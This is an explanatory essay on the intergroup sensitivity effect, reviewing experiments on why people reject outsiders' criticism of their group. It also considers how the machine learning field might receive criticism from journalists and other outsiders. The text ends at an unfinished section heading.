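# The intergroup sensitivity effect and how the machine learning field receives criticism from outsiders

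## What the intergroup sensitivity effect is

The intergroup sensitivity effect is the tendency to react more negatively to criticism of one's group when it comes from an outsider than when a member says the same thing. For example, a machine learning researcher might end a conference talk by saying, "People in this field claim more than their experiments support." Some of the audience might agree, and the rest might argue about which papers the speaker means. If the effect holds in machine learning, some of the people who took this calmly would be insulted if a journalist wrote the same sentence, and would question the journalist's motives.

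That example is made up. The experiments that established the effect studied Australians and university students, and later ones studied employees, religious believers and citizens of several other countries. The results for those groups are fairly clear, but it is harder to say how far they apply to machine learning researchers.

An in-group is a group that a person identifies with, and an out-group is one that the person does not belong to. An insider critic belongs to the group being criticized, and an outsider critic does not. Whether a critic counts as an insider depends on which group the criticism makes relevant. An Australian physicist who criticizes Australian physics is an insider to other Australian physicists, but a French physicist who makes the same criticism could seem like an insider or an outsider, depending on whether the listener is thinking about physics or about Australia.

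### Groups and self-regard

Psychologists usually start their explanation with social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people sort themselves and others into groups and base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to. *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations* (Rivera, Vu and Backstrom, 2024) describes the resulting hypothesis that people gain self-esteem from seeing their own group as distinct and better, which pushes them to favour it over others.

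This can happen even when the groups are new and superficial. In the classic experiments, which Tan (2016) recounts in *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, researchers divided people by their taste in paintings or by a coin toss, and participants still gave more resources to members of their own group. Tan found the intergroup sensitivity effect itself between similarly superficial groups, "overestimators" and "underestimators" in a dot-estimation task.

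If part of a person's self-regard rests on a group, an attack on the group is partly an attack on the person. This alone does not explain why people accept criticism more readily from members than from outsiders, because a member's criticism also makes the group look bad and might be resented more, as disloyalty. The explanation also depends on listeners' tendency to assume that a member cares about the group and means to help it. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tied the effect to this perceived constructiveness. Self-regard also cannot easily explain why *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups* (Sutton, Elder and Douglas, 2006) found a similar preference among bystanders, who had no stake in the criticized group.

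### The 2002 experiments

The founding study is Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson's *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002). In the first experiment, Australians read a script in which a speaker from Australia or another country made negative or positive comments about Australia. Readers tolerated criticism from a fellow Australian surprisingly well but responded defensively to criticism from a foreigner. A second experiment found the same pattern using the identity of "university student" instead of nationality. In a third, Hornsey and colleagues looked at why, and found that readers saw the insider's criticism as more legitimate and more constructive.

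Defensiveness here means rejecting a criticism, disliking the critic or doubting the critic's motives. Researchers who study the effect mostly measure defensiveness with questionnaires. According to Tan, they typically ask how much people agree with the comments, how constructive they find them, how much negativity the comments arouse, and what they think of the critic's personality.

In a follow-up study, which the University of Queensland described in *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), Hornsey showed Australians the transcript of an interview whose speaker called Australians uncultured, intolerant of Asians and racist towards Aborigines. Most readers agreed when the speaker was supposedly Australian, and only 5% strongly disagreed, but half strongly disagreed when the speaker was supposedly English. These percentages count only strong disagreement, so they give little indication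 of how much the average response shifted.

The claim that both speakers use the same words is not quite true. In *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) had their insider critic talk about "our" workplace and their outsider critic about "your" workplace, a wording they adopted from the 2002 study. This is natural English, but it means that the speaker's membership and a pronoun that reminds the listener of it change at the same time. The pronoun might therefore be causing the effect.

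Differences in wording probably don't explain all of the intergroup sensitivity effect. In *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025) took four critical comments about what people from a given country are like to work with and randomly attributed them to insiders or outsiders, so the wording was the same for both kinds of critic over the whole sample. The 2,207 participants in China, Canada and Japan still rated criticism of their own country as less constructive and more threatening when it came from a foreigner.

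### The effect as a difference, and the role of praise

With the wording held constant, the effect is a subtraction:

Effect = (average negativity towards the outsider's criticism) − (average negativity towards the insider's criticism)

A result above zero means the outsider gets the worse reception. The subtraction matters because people dislike most criticism. If readers give an outsider's complaint a negativity score of 5 out of 7, we can't tell whether the effect is present without knowing what score they would have given the same complaint from an insider. If that score is also 5, they dislike the complaint regardless of who makes it.

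The gap could also arise because people simply like foreigners less, whatever foreigners say. This is why Hornsey and colleagues included praise. Suppose readers score an outsider's criticism at 5 and an insider's at 4, where higher scores are worse, and score an outsider's praise at 3 and an insider's at 2. Both gaps are 1, so the sensible conclusion is that readers rate outsiders one point worse whether they criticize or praise. If instead both kinds of praise score 2, the praise gap is zero, and general dislike cannot account for the criticism gap. The relevant measure is therefore the criticism gap minus the praise gap.

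The 2002 results fit the second pattern. According to Adelman and Verkuyten's summary in *Rules of engagement* (2019), people were equally open to positive messages about their group from insiders and outsiders, and became more defensive only when an outsider criticised it. In line with social identity theory, they suggest that praise adds to a group's good image whatever its source, so listeners have no reason to care who gives it.

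People do not always respond equally well to praise from insiders and outsiders. In *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023), African American, European American and Latino students all showed the usual effect for criticism. Unexpectedly, the European American students responded better to praise from someone of another race than from someone of their own. A second study found the same result among non-students and linked it to a wish to respond without prejudice. This complicates the idea that praise is a neutral baseline, but a general dislike of outsiders still can't explain the effect, since people who resented outsiders' criticism preferred their praise.

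### How large the difference is

Studies use different scales, so a gap of one point may be large in one study and trivial in another. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result is the effect size d, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

For example, Liang and colleagues asked 452 people recruited online to imagine working for a company called Sun Group, which had just bought a smaller one called Moon Group. A colleague named Alex, from one company or the other, then complained about Sun Group's culture and leadership. Participants rated the complaint's negativity from 1 to 5. The average was 3.49 when Alex came from Moon Group and 2.71 when Alex came from their own company. The standard deviations were 1.08 and 1.13, so the difference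 of 0.78 is about 0.71 standard deviations.

An effect size of 0.71 means that, if the ratings follow a bell curve and we draw one person at random from each condition, the one who heard the outsider will give the harsher rating about 69 times in 100. With no effect, it would be 50. So the effect is real enough in this experiment, but many people who heard the outsider gave milder ratings than people who heard the insider.

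The effect was smaller in another experiment with 587 people and the same complaint, where d was 0.28, which brings the 69 down to about 58. The second scenario described Moon Group in flattering terms, which may have made participants more receptive to its employee. Liang and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt in which many participants failed the comprehension check and the effect was not statistically significant. The much bigger study by Thürmer and colleagues found values between 0.19 and 0.32 for criticism of participants' own country, depending on the measure. (Each of their participants judged both insiders and outsiders, and their d is the average gap between those judgments divided by the spread of the gaps across participants, so the comparison with Liang is rough.) Together, these results suggest a small effect that is sometimes medium.

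The intergroup sensitivity effect is a difference between averages, so nobody can identify it outside the laboratory from a single angry reply. A researcher who snaps at a journalist might have snapped at a colleague too.

### The machine learning field and its critics

The machine learning field has no formal membership comparable to Australian citizenship, so any account of its insiders needs a working definition. Here the field means the people who publish machine learning research or build machine learning systems professionally, in universities and companies. Its main conferences include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. This definition includes an engineer who trains models for a living but has never published a paper, and excludes a philosopher who writes about chatbots unless they also publish machine learning research.

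Some of the field's critics are its own researchers, who complain about exaggerated claims and weak methods as well as danger. AI ethicists study the present harms of AI, such as bias and surveillance. Cognitive scientists study how minds perceive, learn and reason, so they are well placed to dispute claims that a machine now does the same. Rationalists, the community around the internet forum LessWrong, argued early that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, and their community largely grew up outside academic machine learning. Journalists report on all of this to the public. In research on the effect, Rösler and colleagues (2021) mention journalists as an example of outside critics whom groups often refuse to hear.

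These categories overlap, since some AI ethicists and some people who worry about catastrophe are machine learning researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety research back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, but much of that research now appears at the field's own conferences. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted the authors by the keywords in their work. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had touched on both subjects. Even so, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category.

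The 51% is probably too high, since one stray keyword could be enough to make an author "mixed". The figures still suggest that a person can more easily share topics with two communities than have working relationships in both. They also show that the labels "ethicist" and "safety researcher" don't reliably identify outsiders, since many of these authors publish in the same places as the people they criticise.

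When a critic could be either an insider or an outsider, the criticism itself makes listeners less likely to see the critic as an insider. Rabinovich, Morton and colleagues (2013) found this in *The password is praise*. They gave 116 British adults an unsigned article that either praised or criticised Britain's environmental record, and asked how likely it was that the writer came from the United Kingdom. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating was 5.29 for the article that praised Britain and 4.18 for the one that criticised it. A later experiment used a psychology student from a neighbouring university, who shared the readers' subject but not their institution. Readers were again less ready to see the critic as one of their own.

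Membership can be unclear when someone belongs to two groups. Colleagues may start to think of a machine learning researcher who takes up ethics as "an ethicist" at about the time the researcher begins criticizing the field. If we then call the researcher an outsider because the field treated them as one, and cite that treatment as evidence that the field rejects outsiders, our argument is circular. It is safer to determine membership by what the critic had published or built before making the criticism.

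### What to look for in a reaction

Real disputes have no rating scales, so the evidence consists of blog posts, open letters, conference policies and many sarcastic remarks. Three questions help to sort it.

- Did anyone answer the message? Suppose the journalist's complaint about exaggerated claims names five papers. An answer would defend those papers or concede the point.
- What did people say about the critic? Remarks about the journalist's training, employer or motives belong here, and so do compliments.
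- Did practice change? Authors might report their results more carefully, or a conference might alter its rules for reviewers.

How people treat a critic can differ from whether they act on the criticism. Researchers may be rude about a journalist but quietly fix the problem, or thank a colleague and change nothing. Ratings of the message and the messenger differ somewhat even in the laboratory. In the first experiment by Liang and colleagues, Alex's group affected ratings of the complaint (d = 0.71) more than ratings of Alex's personality (d = 0.47).

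A hostile answer is also not necessarily defensive, because some criticism is wrong and its targets are entitled to say so. Experiments control for the quality of the criticism by having the insider and the outsider make the same points. In a real dispute the two have nearly always said different things, which may explain why people reacted to them differently.

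## Why the same words seem hostile from an outsider

Criticism is ambiguous. An Australian who hears that Australians are racist can take the remark as an insult or as encouragement to do better. Tan, drawing on earlier work by Hornsey, points out that criticism threatens a group's image in the short term but can help the group improve in the long term, so a critic's motives might be anything from hostile to kind. Listeners have to guess the motive, and often their only clue is which group the critic belongs to.

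The usual explanation of the intergroup sensitivity effect rests on this guess. When the English speaker calls Australians racist and uncultured, an Australian reader first infers a motive, perhaps that the speaker looks down on Australians, and then concludes that the remarks are an attack and not an attempt to help. The reader considers whether Australians really are racist only after that, and by then does not want to agree. If the speaker is Australian, the reader starts with a kinder guess. Hornsey told the University of Queensland that people assume insiders speak "with the best interests of the group at heart" and that outsiders are "trying to be destructive".

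The obvious rival explanation is that foreigners usually know less about Australia than Australians do. A sensible reader might therefore give foreigners' opinions less weight even if they clearly meant well, in which case the effect would have little to do with defensiveness.

### Experience and motive

Hornsey and Imani ran three experiments to separate these explanations. In the first two, Australians responded to criticism of Australia from a fellow Australian or a foreigner. According to the University of Queensland, some of the foreigners had lived and worked in Australia for several years, and others had never been there. The long-term residents met just as much defensiveness as the foreigners who had never visited, which suggests that ignorance was not the problem. Both groups met more defensiveness than the Australian critic. The interview with the English speaker comes from this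 research. Readers found that speaker less likable than the Australian one and felt more negative emotion.

Hornsey and Imani then used mediation analysis to look for what explained the effect. A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its result, as a drought raises the price of bread by shrinking the harvest. To test for one, researchers check whether the gap between insider and outsider shrinks when they compare people who gave the same rating on the supposed mediator. In these experiments, perceived constructiveness mediated the effect, but perceived experience did not.

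The third experiment complicates this a little. Experience again didn't help foreign critics, but inexperience could hurt Australian ones. Perhaps an Australian who barely knows Australia doesn't seem to care much about it, which would fit the motive account. Or perhaps readers do value knowledge, but only in a critic whose intentions they already trust.

The experiments rule out the simplest version of the ignorance explanation for Australians hearing criticism of Australia, but not for every group. In the Netherlands, Adelman and Verkuyten found that people considered internal critics better informed as well as more constructive. In machine learning, some outside critics have never trained a model, so expertise is a more serious alternative explanation.

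### Weak attachment and strong arguments

If listeners tolerate criticism from insiders because they assume insiders care about the group, an insider who plainly doesn't care should lose that tolerance. Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe (2004) tested this in *You can criticize because you care*. Tan reports that the effect disappeared when listeners saw the insider as only weakly identified with the group. Based on this result, an Australian critic who says that being Australian has never meant much to her can expect no more tolerance than a foreigner.

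This is good, though not quite conclusive, evidence for the motive account, because the critic's membership stays the same while her apparent attachment changes. Listeners who learn that she feels little attachment to Australia may stop thinking of her as properly Australian and see her as an outsider. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would need to ask listeners both whether they think the critic means well and whether they see her as one of them.

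If suspicion of the critic comes before any interest in the content, an outsider should gain little from arguing well. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, compared four models of how the quality of an argument might change the effect. They found that quality affected responses to insiders but not to outsiders. It would have been just as reasonable to expect good arguments to help every critic, or to help outsiders most, since insiders already have the listener's goodwill. Esposo and colleagues call their result a "somewhat depressing conclusion" for outsiders who want a group to reform.

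The gap between insiders and outsiders should therefore be widest when the criticism is good, because insiders lose some of their usual advantage if their argument is weak, while a strong argument doesn't help outsiders. If this holds in machine learning, a journalist who complains about exaggerated claims would gain little by checking the papers more carefully, but a researcher making the same complaint would gain a lot.

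*Shooting the messenger* found that better arguments did not detectably improve the average response to outsiders. Its subtitle says that critical outsiders are rejected "regardless of argument quality", which sounds worse than it is. The gap between responses to insiders and outsiders is usually small or medium, so many listeners accept what an outsider tells them. The study could have missed a real improvement, but the difference in argument quality was large enough to affect how people responded to insiders, so it can't have been trivial.

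### Criticism of morals and criticism of competence

How people react to criticism may also depend on the kind of fault it describes. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don’t tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, note that earlier studies of the effect mixed criticism of people's morality, such as calling them racist, with criticism of their competence, such as telling them that they live in an ivory tower. People generally care more about being seen as moral than as capable, and feel better able to fix a lack of skill than a moral failure. Rösler and colleagues therefore expected people to take criticism of their competence better, even from outsiders.

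They tested this with memories of real criticism at work. Participants described times when someone other than their boss had criticized them, either from their own group, such as their team, or from another group, such as a different department. Some remembered being told that they worked too slowly or forgot tasks. Others recalled criticism of their morals, such as being told that they had lied about doing a task or accepted gifts from customers. All of these criticisms were of individuals, not groups, so the results apply to the intergroup sensitivity effect only by analogy.

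In the first study, 196 people each recalled one critic from inside their group and one from outside. On scales from 1 to 7, they judged the outsider and the outsider's criticism more negatively (4.82 against 3.90) and said they had accepted and acted on that criticism less (3.24 against 3.93). Whether the criticism was of their competence or their morality made no clear difference to either rating, but people who recalled criticism of their competence were somewhat keener to improve.

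The second study was better suited to comparing the two kinds of fault, because each of its 385 participants recalled one of each.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Competence | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Negative view of the critic and the criticism | 4.34 | 4.73 |
| Motivation to improve | 3.15 | 2.60 |
| Accepting and acting on the criticism | 3.42 | 2.86 |

The last difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is small but not negligible. Moral criticism's one advantage was that it produced slightly more guilt and shame, and people who felt more of these were more likely to act on the criticism. This made up for only a little of what moral criticism lost by making people suspicious and discouraged.

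Criticism of competence worked better than criticism of morals, whether it came from insiders or outsiders. The gap between insiders and outsiders did not depend on which was criticized, so an outsider who talks about skill instead of morals can expect a better reception, but still a worse one than an insider would get for the same remark. The gap was less clear in this second study than in the first. Participants still thought worse of outsiders, but the difference in how far they acted on the criticism was not statistically significant.

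A charge of hype can be about competence or morality. A critic who says that researchers tested a model on too few examples is criticizing their competence, while one who says that they knew the result was weak and announced it anyway is calling them dishonest. Charges of recklessness are mostly moral, since they accuse people of putting others in danger for money or prestige, but a critic can also criticize the builders' skill by saying that they don't know how to control what they are building. Rösler and colleagues suggest criticizing competence rather than morality when both criticisms would be honest. In their example, a worker lied about finishing a task, and a critic could confront the worker about either the lie or the unfinished work.

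If the workplace results carry over to machine learning, researchers would resent an accusation of recklessness more than a complaint about testing, whoever makes it. If outsiders make such moral accusations more often than insiders do, researchers would react worse to outsiders even if they didn't care who was speaking.

### Whether suspicion comes before rejection

According to the motive account, people reject an outsider's criticism because they suspect the outsider's motives. But the rejection could come first. A reader might dislike a foreigner's remark at once, reject it, and attribute bad motives to the speaker only later, when answering a questionnaire, to justify the rejection.

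Researchers can't use mediation analysis to tell these two explanations apart. In both, the readers who think the critic meant well are also the ones who accept the criticism, so the gap between responses to insiders and outsiders will shrink when researchers compare readers with the same opinion of the critic's intentions.

Most studies ask about motives after people have read the criticism, so they can't show whether suspicion or anger comes first. In their three-country study, Thürmer and colleagues asked after each comment whether it was constructive, whether its writer cared about the country and whether they had its best interests in mind. For criticism of participants' own country, the gap between insider and outsider critics was larger on these questions (d = 0.32) than for anger (0.21) or threat (0.19). We would expect this if suspicion came first and only partly turned into anger,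 but also if bad intentions are simply the easiest thing to hold against a foreigner.

The problem is worse when a study relies on people's memories. In the first workplace study by Rösler and colleagues, a negative view of the critic and a lack of motivation to improve together accounted for the whole difference in how far people acted on criticism from insiders and outsiders. Emotional reactions did not significantly account for any of it. But someone who ignored a colleague's advice months ago may have decided only afterwards that the colleague was being spiteful, so this finding is weaker support for the chain than it seems.

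It is also unclear whether the steps are separate. Rösler and colleagues asked about the critic's intentions, trust in the critic and the credibility of the criticism. The answers correlated so strongly that the researchers combined them into a single scale. People may form one impression of the critic and the criticism, which psychologists then divide into stages.

The content of a criticism might also matter earlier than the chain allows. In *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism*, Ma (2019) proposes a model in which the accuracy of a criticism affects how constructive the critic seems. This is plausible, since one way to judge whether people mean well is to check whether what they say is true. In the main experiment, with 457 participants, Ma reports null effects of the critic's group membership and puts more weight on the message and its setting. A single null result is weak evidence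 against the many studies that find the effect, but the order Ma proposes should be tested separately.

Asking about motives before the criticism arrives is a better way to establish the order. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2024) did this with 44 Dutch participants in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*. In each of 80 rounds, participants divided an imaginary €20 between themselves and a charity. They then saw a person's face on a background whose colour showed whether that person's attitude to sharing money was similar to or different from their own. Participants rated the person's intentions before seeing the person's verdict, which was a word such as "uncooperative" if they had chosen selfishly.

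Among participants who had not yet learned anything about the critics' intentions, those ratings were 0.74 points lower for outsiders on a 1-to-7 scale. Nobody had seen the verdict yet, so the ratings can't have been excuses for rejecting it. Participants knew they had been selfish and had been through earlier rounds, though, so they could probably guess what was coming and may have been preparing excuses. Still, this is the clearest sign that suspicion can come before the criticism.

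The study does not show that suspicion leads to rejection. The 15 participants who never learned the critics' intentions rated insiders' and outsiders' verdicts only 0.16 points apart in fairness. The gap may be small partly because people found nearly all the negative verdicts unfair, which left little room to rate outsiders lower. Early suspicion also can't fully explain the intergroup sensitivity effect, because in the 2002 experiments people welcomed praise from outsiders as much as praise from insiders. People's prior assumptions about outsiders seem to matter mainly when the comments are negative.

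### Changing the motive directly

The most informative experiment would vary what readers believe about the critic's motive while keeping the words and the critic's group the same. A third party might tell readers that the foreign critic has spent years raising money for Australian schools, or that the Australian critic is angry about losing a job. If suspicion about motive causes the effect, readers should respond equally well to the two critics when they believe both mean well, and equally badly when they believe both are spiteful. If suspicion is only an excuse, readers should admit that the foreigner means well but still reject the criticism, perhaps because of its tone.

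In the donation experiment, some critics said that they wanted to help, and others that they seemed to be better people than the participant. When critics gave a reason, the gap in assumed intentions between insiders and outsiders fell from 0.74 to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in fairness ratings also fell, from 0.16 to 0.03, but Rösler and colleagues could not show that this drop was more than chance. Claiming to help rather than claiming superiority raised ratings of intentions by nearly two points, but ratings of fairness by only a quarter of a point. In this experiment, therefore, a large change in beliefs about motive produced only a small change in judgments of fairness.

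Even that small change is hard to interpret. "I want to help you" is more pleasant to read than "I seem to be a better person than you are", so participants may have been reacting to the critics' manners rather than their motive. The second experiment, with 34 participants, added rounds in which the critics gave no reason. Participants still rated verdicts as fairer when critics offered help than when they gave no reason, by about a tenth of a point, but the researchers did not ask about assumed intentions this time. Stating good intentions may help critics whatever the explanation. Testing the chain this way would require a larger sample and a way to convey the motive without changing the message.

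A project in Austria plans to do something of this kind. According to the FWF, the Austrian Science Fund, its central claim is that people reject outsiders' criticism because they attribute malicious motives to the critics. The plan includes large online experiments with moderation-of-process designs, in which researchers strengthen or block the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes. The University of Salzburg's *ISEai FWF Project* web page lists three key publications from 2024 to 2026, all co-authored by Thürmer, on collective action across cultures, aggression among Austrian football supporters and the rejection of other groups' calls for climate action. None of the titles mentions an experiment that manipulates the critic's motive.

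## Whether people defend their group or apply a general rule

An Australian who objects when an English person criticises Australia may be defending her country. Or she may believe that people should criticise only their own countries, in which case she should object just as much when an Australian criticises England. The 2002 experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because everyone who judged the critics belonged to the group being criticised.

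Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing bystanders, people who judge criticism of a group they don't belong to. If the intergroup sensitivity effect comes from defending one's own group, bystanders shouldn't show it, since a Briton, for example, has no Australian self-image to protect. But they should show it about as strongly as members do if it comes from a general rule that people should criticise only their own group.

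If people are defending their group, those who care most about it should object most to outside criticism, whereas a general rule should matter to anyone who has learned it. People who follow the rule should also disapprove when a fellow member criticises another group, even though loyalty would lead them to side with that member.

Suspicion of the critic's motives could come from defending the group or from applying a general rule. A member may suspect an outsider because the criticism hurts, and a bystander may suspect the same outsider because people who attack other groups often mean harm.

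### British readers and criticism of Australia

Sutton and colleagues had British participants read criticism of Australians attributed either to an Australian or to an American, a Canadian or a New Zealander. In two studies, participants responded more favourably to the speaker and the comments when the critic was Australian. In the second study, the critic's perceived motives explained this preference rather than the critic's experience of Australia, as Hornsey and Imani had found among Australians. In a third study, people agreed with general statements that criticism from inside a group is more acceptable than criticism from outside.

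This is hard to explain if people are only defending their own group. Britons may feel close enough to Australians to take offence on their behalf, but they presumably feel close to Canadians and New Zealanders too, and they still preferred the Australian critic.

The British readers may not have been applying a rule. Sutton and colleagues think people expect insiders to criticise out of care and outsiders to criticise as an attack. If so, the readers may mostly have been guessing at the critic's intentions. If they were only guessing, they would not object to an outsider with obviously good intentions, whereas people following a rule of etiquette would.

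People may also drop a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Adelman and Verkuyten make this point about the British studies, where nobody's own country was at stake. They add that a later study by Sutton's team, which varied both the critic's group and the target's, gave mixed results.

### A poster in Gouda

Adelman and Verkuyten therefore chose a subject on which their participants had something to lose. In three experiments, ethnic Dutch people read about a man in the city of Gouda who put up a poster about the arrival of refugees in the Netherlands. The man was named either Johan Kok, a typical Dutch name, or Yusuf Hamdi, a Middle Eastern one. His poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for the problems. Participants said on 7-point scales whether they agreed with him, whether others should let him express his view this way, and whether he should take the poster down.

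If people simply favour their own group, Kok should do better than Hamdi with either poster. If they apply the general rule, Kok should do better when he blames the Dutch, and Hamdi should do better when he blames refugees.

The results fit the general rule better. In the first study, with 808 people, Dutch participants agreed less with Kok, a fellow Dutchman, when he blamed refugees (an average of 2.96) than when he blamed the Dutch (3.75). Average agreement with Hamdi was 3.21 when he blamed refugees and 2.92 when he blamed the Dutch, a difference just short of statistical significance.

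One weakness was that Hamdi, according to the story, had grown up in the Netherlands, so participants may not have thought of him as an insider among refugees. The second study, with 404 people, kept this description and found weaker effects. In the third, with 369 people, Adelman and Verkuyten described him as a former refugee. The table gives the effect sizes (d) comparing insider critics (Kok on the Dutch, Hamdi on refugees) with outsider critics, and every difference favours the insider.

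| Measure | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the poster | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Allowing the poster | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Wanting it removed | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Finding it constructive | – | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Thinking the critic well informed | – | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Constructiveness and expertise together statistically explained nearly all of the preference for insiders. In Study 3, outsiders got 0.53 points less agreement than insiders. Perceived constructiveness accounted for 0.28 of this and perceived expertise for 0.18, and the remaining 0.07 was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures should be treated with some caution because the constructiveness question asked whether the poster made a positive contribution to the debate, which is close to asking whether the participant agreed with the poster.

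How strongly participants felt Dutch made no difference to the results. This is only weak evidence against the idea that they were defending their group, because the average answer was about 8.5 out of 10, which left few weakly attached people for comparison.

### Splitting the gap into rule and preference

The design allows a rough estimate of how much each process contributes. These are the average agreement scores from Study 3:

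| Critic | Blames the Dutch | Blames refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 3.47 | 2.98 |
| Former refugee | 2.75 | 3.35 |

Suppose that the rule gives any insider an advantage over any outsider, and that Dutch participants also have a preference for Dutch critics, whoever the target is. When the target is the Dutch, the Dutch critic benefits from both, so the gap between the critics is the rule plus the preference:

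3.47 − 2.75 = 0.72

When the target is refugees, the rule favours the former refugee but the preference still favours the Dutch critic. The gap is now the rule minus the preference:

3.35 − 2.98 = 0.37

Adding the two gaps cancels the preference, and subtracting them cancels the rule:

Rule = (0.72 + 0.37) / 2 ≈ 0.55

Preference = (0.72 − 0.37) / 2 ≈ 0.18

Both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.31, so the rule is clearly above zero in this study, but the preference could be zero. The same calculation for the larger Study 1 gives 0.54 for the rule and 0.29 for the preference, both clearly above zero.

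However, this calculation treats defence as a general liking for Dutch critics. Defence could instead be a narrower reaction that occurs only when an outsider attacks the Dutch, which would give people no reason to side with a Dutch critic of refugees. On that assumption, the refugee gap measures only the rule, and the amount by which the Dutch gap exceeds it measures defence. The Dutch gap in Study 3 then splits almost evenly, with 0.37 for the rule and 0.35 for defence. In Study 1, the rule accounts for 0.25 and defence for 0.58.

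The same scores can therefore make either group defence or a general rule look more important. Adelman and Verkuyten say that the evidence was weaker when refugees were the target, and that both processes may operate at once, with defence mattering more to targets and the rule more to bystanders.

Another possible explanation is that participants were protecting a weak group. Psychologists have found a norm against criticising the weak, called the David and Goliath principle, which could explain why participants disliked Kok's attack on refugees. Adelman and Verkuyten reply that participants did not protect refugees from criticism by other refugees. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since people might protect a weak group from the strong but still accept its members criticising one another. The British studies are more helpful here because few people think of Australians as a weak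 group.

### A larger effect in bystanders

In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) expected group defence to explain people's responses better than a general rule when acting on annoyance required a sacrifice. They argued that a rule might influence questionnaire answers, but that only people strongly attached to their group would give something up to act on their annoyance. They preregistered the experiment, recording its design and predictions before collecting the data. The experiment varied whether the critic belonged to the criticised group, and whether that group was the participants' own or one they had no connection to.

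Their prediction failed. Members showed the usual effect, but bystanders showed an even larger one, in their ratings and in actions that left them worse off. *Why punish critical outgroup commenters?* (McCrea, Erion and Thürmer, 2021) reports the same pattern in a registered experiment with more than 800 people.

McCrea and colleagues did find that membership mattered, but in a different way. People reacted more harshly to any criticism of their own group, whether it came from an insider or an outsider. This looks like defence, but it adds the same amount to both sides of the subtraction that defines the intergroup sensitivity effect, and so it cancels out. People can be protective of their group without being any more protective against outsiders. (The two experiments disagree on this point, since Thürmer and McCrea found people more sensitive to criticism of the other group than of their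 own.)

If people apply a general rule, the effect should be the same size in bystanders as in members. It may be larger in bystanders because members also dislike an insider's criticism, which leaves less room for them to react more negatively to an outsider's. For example, if members score the insider's criticism at 5 for negativity and the outsider's at 5.5, while bystanders give 3 and 4, the bystanders react less negatively to both critics, but their gap of 1 point is twice the members' gap of 0.5.

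The three-country study by Thürmer and colleagues suggests that whether people defend their group or apply a general rule also depends on where they live. Each participant judged criticism of their own country and of another country. The table shows effect sizes for three of the measures, with members first and bystanders second.

| Country | Constructiveness | Anger | Bonus for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
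| Canada | 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
| Japan | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.20 |
| China | 0.36 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.28 / 0.02 |

Canadian and Japanese participants behaved as people following a general rule would. Chinese participants found outsiders less constructive whoever the target was, but unless the target was China, they were hardly any angrier with outsiders or less generous to them. Thürmer and colleagues had predicted that defence of one's group would produce a larger effect in China for criticism of one's own country, and that a general rule would produce a larger effect overall in Japan. Only the prediction about China came true. With only three countries, many other differences between them could explain the result.

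The study also asked people how appropriate it is to criticise groups they don't belong to. Among those who found this most appropriate, the bystander effect on anger and on the bonus was no longer significant, as we would expect if people were applying a general rule. The other three measures did not show this pattern.

The study materials weaken the case for a general rule because the comments are closer to insults than to criticism. Thürmer and McCrea (2025) print them in full in *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism*. One calls the people of a country "dim-witted", and another says that they "cannot be trusted". A Canadian who reads a Japanese person's opinion that the Chinese are dim-witted may object to the bigotry, but would not necessarily object to a measured complaint from an outsider.

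The comments also differed in their pronouns: insiders said "we" and outsiders said "they". The doubt about the experiments by Liang and colleagues therefore applies here too.

### The case for defence

Some of the best evidence that people defend their group comes from *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, a paper by the same researchers, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, from a few years earlier. They found that an outsider's criticism distracted American students from a word puzzle more than an insider's did, and that this difference was clearer among students who felt attached to their university. Group affirmation, in which people write about a value their group holds dear, made the distraction fade. It is hard to see why a general rule about who may criticise whom would matter less to people who have just written about their own group's work ethic. The researchers concluded that defence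 was the main motive, and doubted that people would act merely because someone had broken a convention.

The later experiments showed that bystanders do act on it. The finding about attachment has not held up well either. It came from an exploratory analysis of 123 students, and Thürmer and colleagues note that large studies, unlike some small ones, have not found a stronger effect in people who identify more with the group. Their own, much larger study found no significant influence of national identification, although answers to the four questions measuring it were not very consistent.

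The affirmation result is harder to dismiss. It was significant in only one of two experiments, but it was reliable when the researchers pooled them. Affirmation stopped students from spending extra time on rebuttals to outsiders, but it did not significantly reduce their attacks on the critic. Perhaps members put work into an answer to defend their group, while the general rule makes everyone think less of the critic. The bystander experiments don't contradict this, because withholding a bonus takes much less effort than writing a rebuttal.

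I tentatively think that people in several countries apply something like a general rule, and that group members also react to defend their group, though nobody has measured well how much this adds. *Behavioral consequences of intergroup sensitivity* (2023), a review of the research on behaviour, still treats the choice between the two explanations as open to debate.

### Onlookers when a journalist criticises machine learning

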